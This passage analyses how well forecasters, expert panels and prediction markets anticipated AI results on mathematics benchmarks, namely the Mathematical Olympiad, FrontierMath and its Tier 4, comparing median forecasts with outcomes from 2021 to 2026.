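The forecasters' error in 2021 may have been specific to MATH, which was then a new test that hardly anyone had tried. Later forecasts about harder mathematics offer a check if they were recorded in advance and the outcome is now known. Such forecasts exist for the International Mathematical Olympiad and for FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI released in late 2024.

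This sample is small and selective. People write forecasting questions about tests that are attracting attention, often because scores are changing or seem about to change. A handful of models produced all the outcomes, which fall between July 2025 and September 2026, and several of the forecasts concern the same number. Some questions are also never resolved. For example, 143 people took part in Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, but Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest problems. The resolved cases can show whether the error of 2021 happened again, but not how often such errors happen.

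### Gold at the Olympiad

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament also estimated when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the world's best school-age mathematicians write proofs for six new problems. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups had thought the eventual MATH result much more likely.

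Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-level score that month. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions, but the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's, so the outcome doesn't depend on OpenAI's grading. Planned Obsolescence notes that the gold-level models all failed on problem 6, typically the hardest.

Three Olympiads were held between the end of the tournament and the result. If 2.3% was the chance of a gold by July 2025, that is about 0.8% per contest, and the experts' 8.6% is about 3%.

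The Olympiad is decades old, so the difficulty of its problems for people was well known. But AI systems had almost no record on it in 2022, much as they had almost none on MATH a year earlier. Gold is also all or nothing, so progress from solving one problem to solving four would not change the answer, whereas a percentage score would give some warning. The case supports the idea that forecasters underestimate first successes, but it is not fully separate evidence because the same people answered the tournament's MATH question in the same months.

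### FrontierMath before and after o3

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI says roughly a quarter are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. As with MATH, a program checks the final answer, but most answers are too complicated to guess.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

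The overall median was close to the result because it pooled two groups of forecasts, one too low and one too high. When the survey opened, it listed the best score so far as 2%. In late December OpenAI announced o3, a successor to its o1 model, and the organizers raised the figure to 24%, noting that it was unconfirmed because of uncertainty about the cost. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points below the final result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards, which puts the two medians at roughly 10% and 50%. Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. With a different mix of early and late entries, the overall median would have been further from the result.

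The early group's median was too low by about 1.8 in log-odds, nearly the same error as the Hypermind crowd's first MATH forecast in 2021, which was too low by 1.94. Half of the survey's respondents thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not inclined to expect slow progress. Within weeks, o3's reported score was more than twice the early group's median forecast for the end of the following year.

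The later group missed by 10 points, but it seems to have predicted the amount of progress well and added it to a starting score that was too high. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own tests of o3, but the survey's organizers settled the question with Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 scored only 18.7%. The predicted rise, from 24% to 50%, was 1.15 in log-odds. The actual rise, from 18.7% to 40.7%, was 1.09.

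Before o3, respondents had to guess whether any existing method would work on these problems. A score of 2% is only a handful of correct answers, too few to show a trend. Once o3 had solved a substantial share of the test, the main uncertainty was how much further similar models would get in a year. Later gains also tend to be smaller. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the second gain is typically about two-thirds the size of the first, measured in log-odds.

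The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, show the same contrast. She entered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and finished third in the survey. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which no model had yet made progress.

Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval. Of the 132 usable intervals for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. But all 132 were forecasts of the same outcome, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would do on the next benchmark.

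### Forecasts that were too high

A sudden jump can also lead people to expect too much. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with half the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The actual result, 40.7%, was 25 points below the median and well outside that range. Only 15 people had entered a forecast, but traders on the betting site Manifold were similarly optimistic that month. In a market with the same title, they gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%.

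The Epoch AI writer who reviewed the survey had made the same mistake. In May 2025 the writer expected the record to end the year clearly above 50%, and even in hindsight did not think 75% had been an unreasonable forecast. Three-quarters of the problems are at graduate level or below, so one might expect a model that could do most graduate-level mathematics to solve about that many. But the difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems a model can solve, partly because an informal argument is enough to reach some answers. The writer also thought that o3's jump had been given too much weight.

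By late October, opinion had overcorrected. Traders on a Manifold market about the same result put the chance of a score below 40% at 73%. The best single run so far had reached 29%, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. Like pass@k, that count includes lucky answers, but it showed that existing models could sometimes solve many more problems than the best single run suggested. Forecasters had no such figure for MATH in 2021.

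### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of AI experts, economists and policy researchers in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's first forecasts for FrontierMath, made when the record was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and members of the public gave 27%, 38% and 50%.

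Some of the more optimistic panelists cited the rapid rise in MATH scores since 2021. Others argued that the fastest progress was over.

| Forecast | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH, 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| AI Digest survey, before o3 | 2% | about 10% | 40.7% | about +1.8 |
| AI Digest survey, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | about −0.4 |
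| Metaculus, February 2025 | 24% | 65.7% | 40.7% | −1.03 |
| Expert panel, mid-2025 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | +0.42 |
| Public sample, mid-2025 | 19% | 27% | 40.7% | +0.62 |

Except for the first row, the table shows forecasts of a single result. The two large underestimates come from people who had seen only scores near zero. After o3, the errors go in both directions and most are much smaller, but the panel was also forecasting over a shorter period, about half a year.

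The panel's error for 2025 was mild. The median expert's 75th percentile was 41.3%, just above the result, while the public's was 35%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has judged its experts more harshly. Its 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Its main example was a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the test's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The institute also cited the earlier misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The 2025 FrontierMath result is also consistent with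 experts underestimating progress, but it is not enough by itself to show that they did so substantially.

The panel's longer forecasts better support that word. On 16 June 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance of a score of at least 80% on the same FrontierMath problems by the end of the year. If they are right, the record will pass the median expert's forecast for 2030 four years early. However, the 99% is a market price rather than a measured score, and Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems four days earlier.

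The panel also forecast progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions of which mathematicians had solved only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Panelists disagreed about whether Olympiad gold was relevant. One mathematician objected that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career. The deadlines are still ahead, so it is too early to judge these forecasts.

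### Tier 4 in 2026

In the summer of 2025, Epoch AI added 50 exceptionally difficult problems to FrontierMath as Tier 4, and the original problems became Tiers 1–3. The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Traders' forecasts for this score were far too low. On 23 February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 13% chance to a score of 80% or more. By 9 May that chance had risen only to 16%, with 4% on a score of 90% or more, according to a later copy of the page. The prices imply a median of about 64% in February and 68% in May, roughly 30 points below Astra's score. The May forecast was still too low even though Tier 4 scores had already made their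 first jump, with one trader noting that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of the problems.

Faults in the test may explain some of the gap. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones among the original 50 in Tier 4. If the stored answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 62% on the old version, less than the traders' median. Some of the errors may not have affected the answers, so the ceiling was between 62% and 100%.

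The corrections cannot account for the whole rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, or 38%. Even if all 18 remained in the new version and the model had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 30 of the new version's 41 private problems, or 73%. Astra solved 40 of the 41, or 97.6%.

Under Manifold's rules, a new version counts if its difficulty is comparable, and Lifland makes the final decision. The market runs until 31 December 2026, so it has no official result yet.
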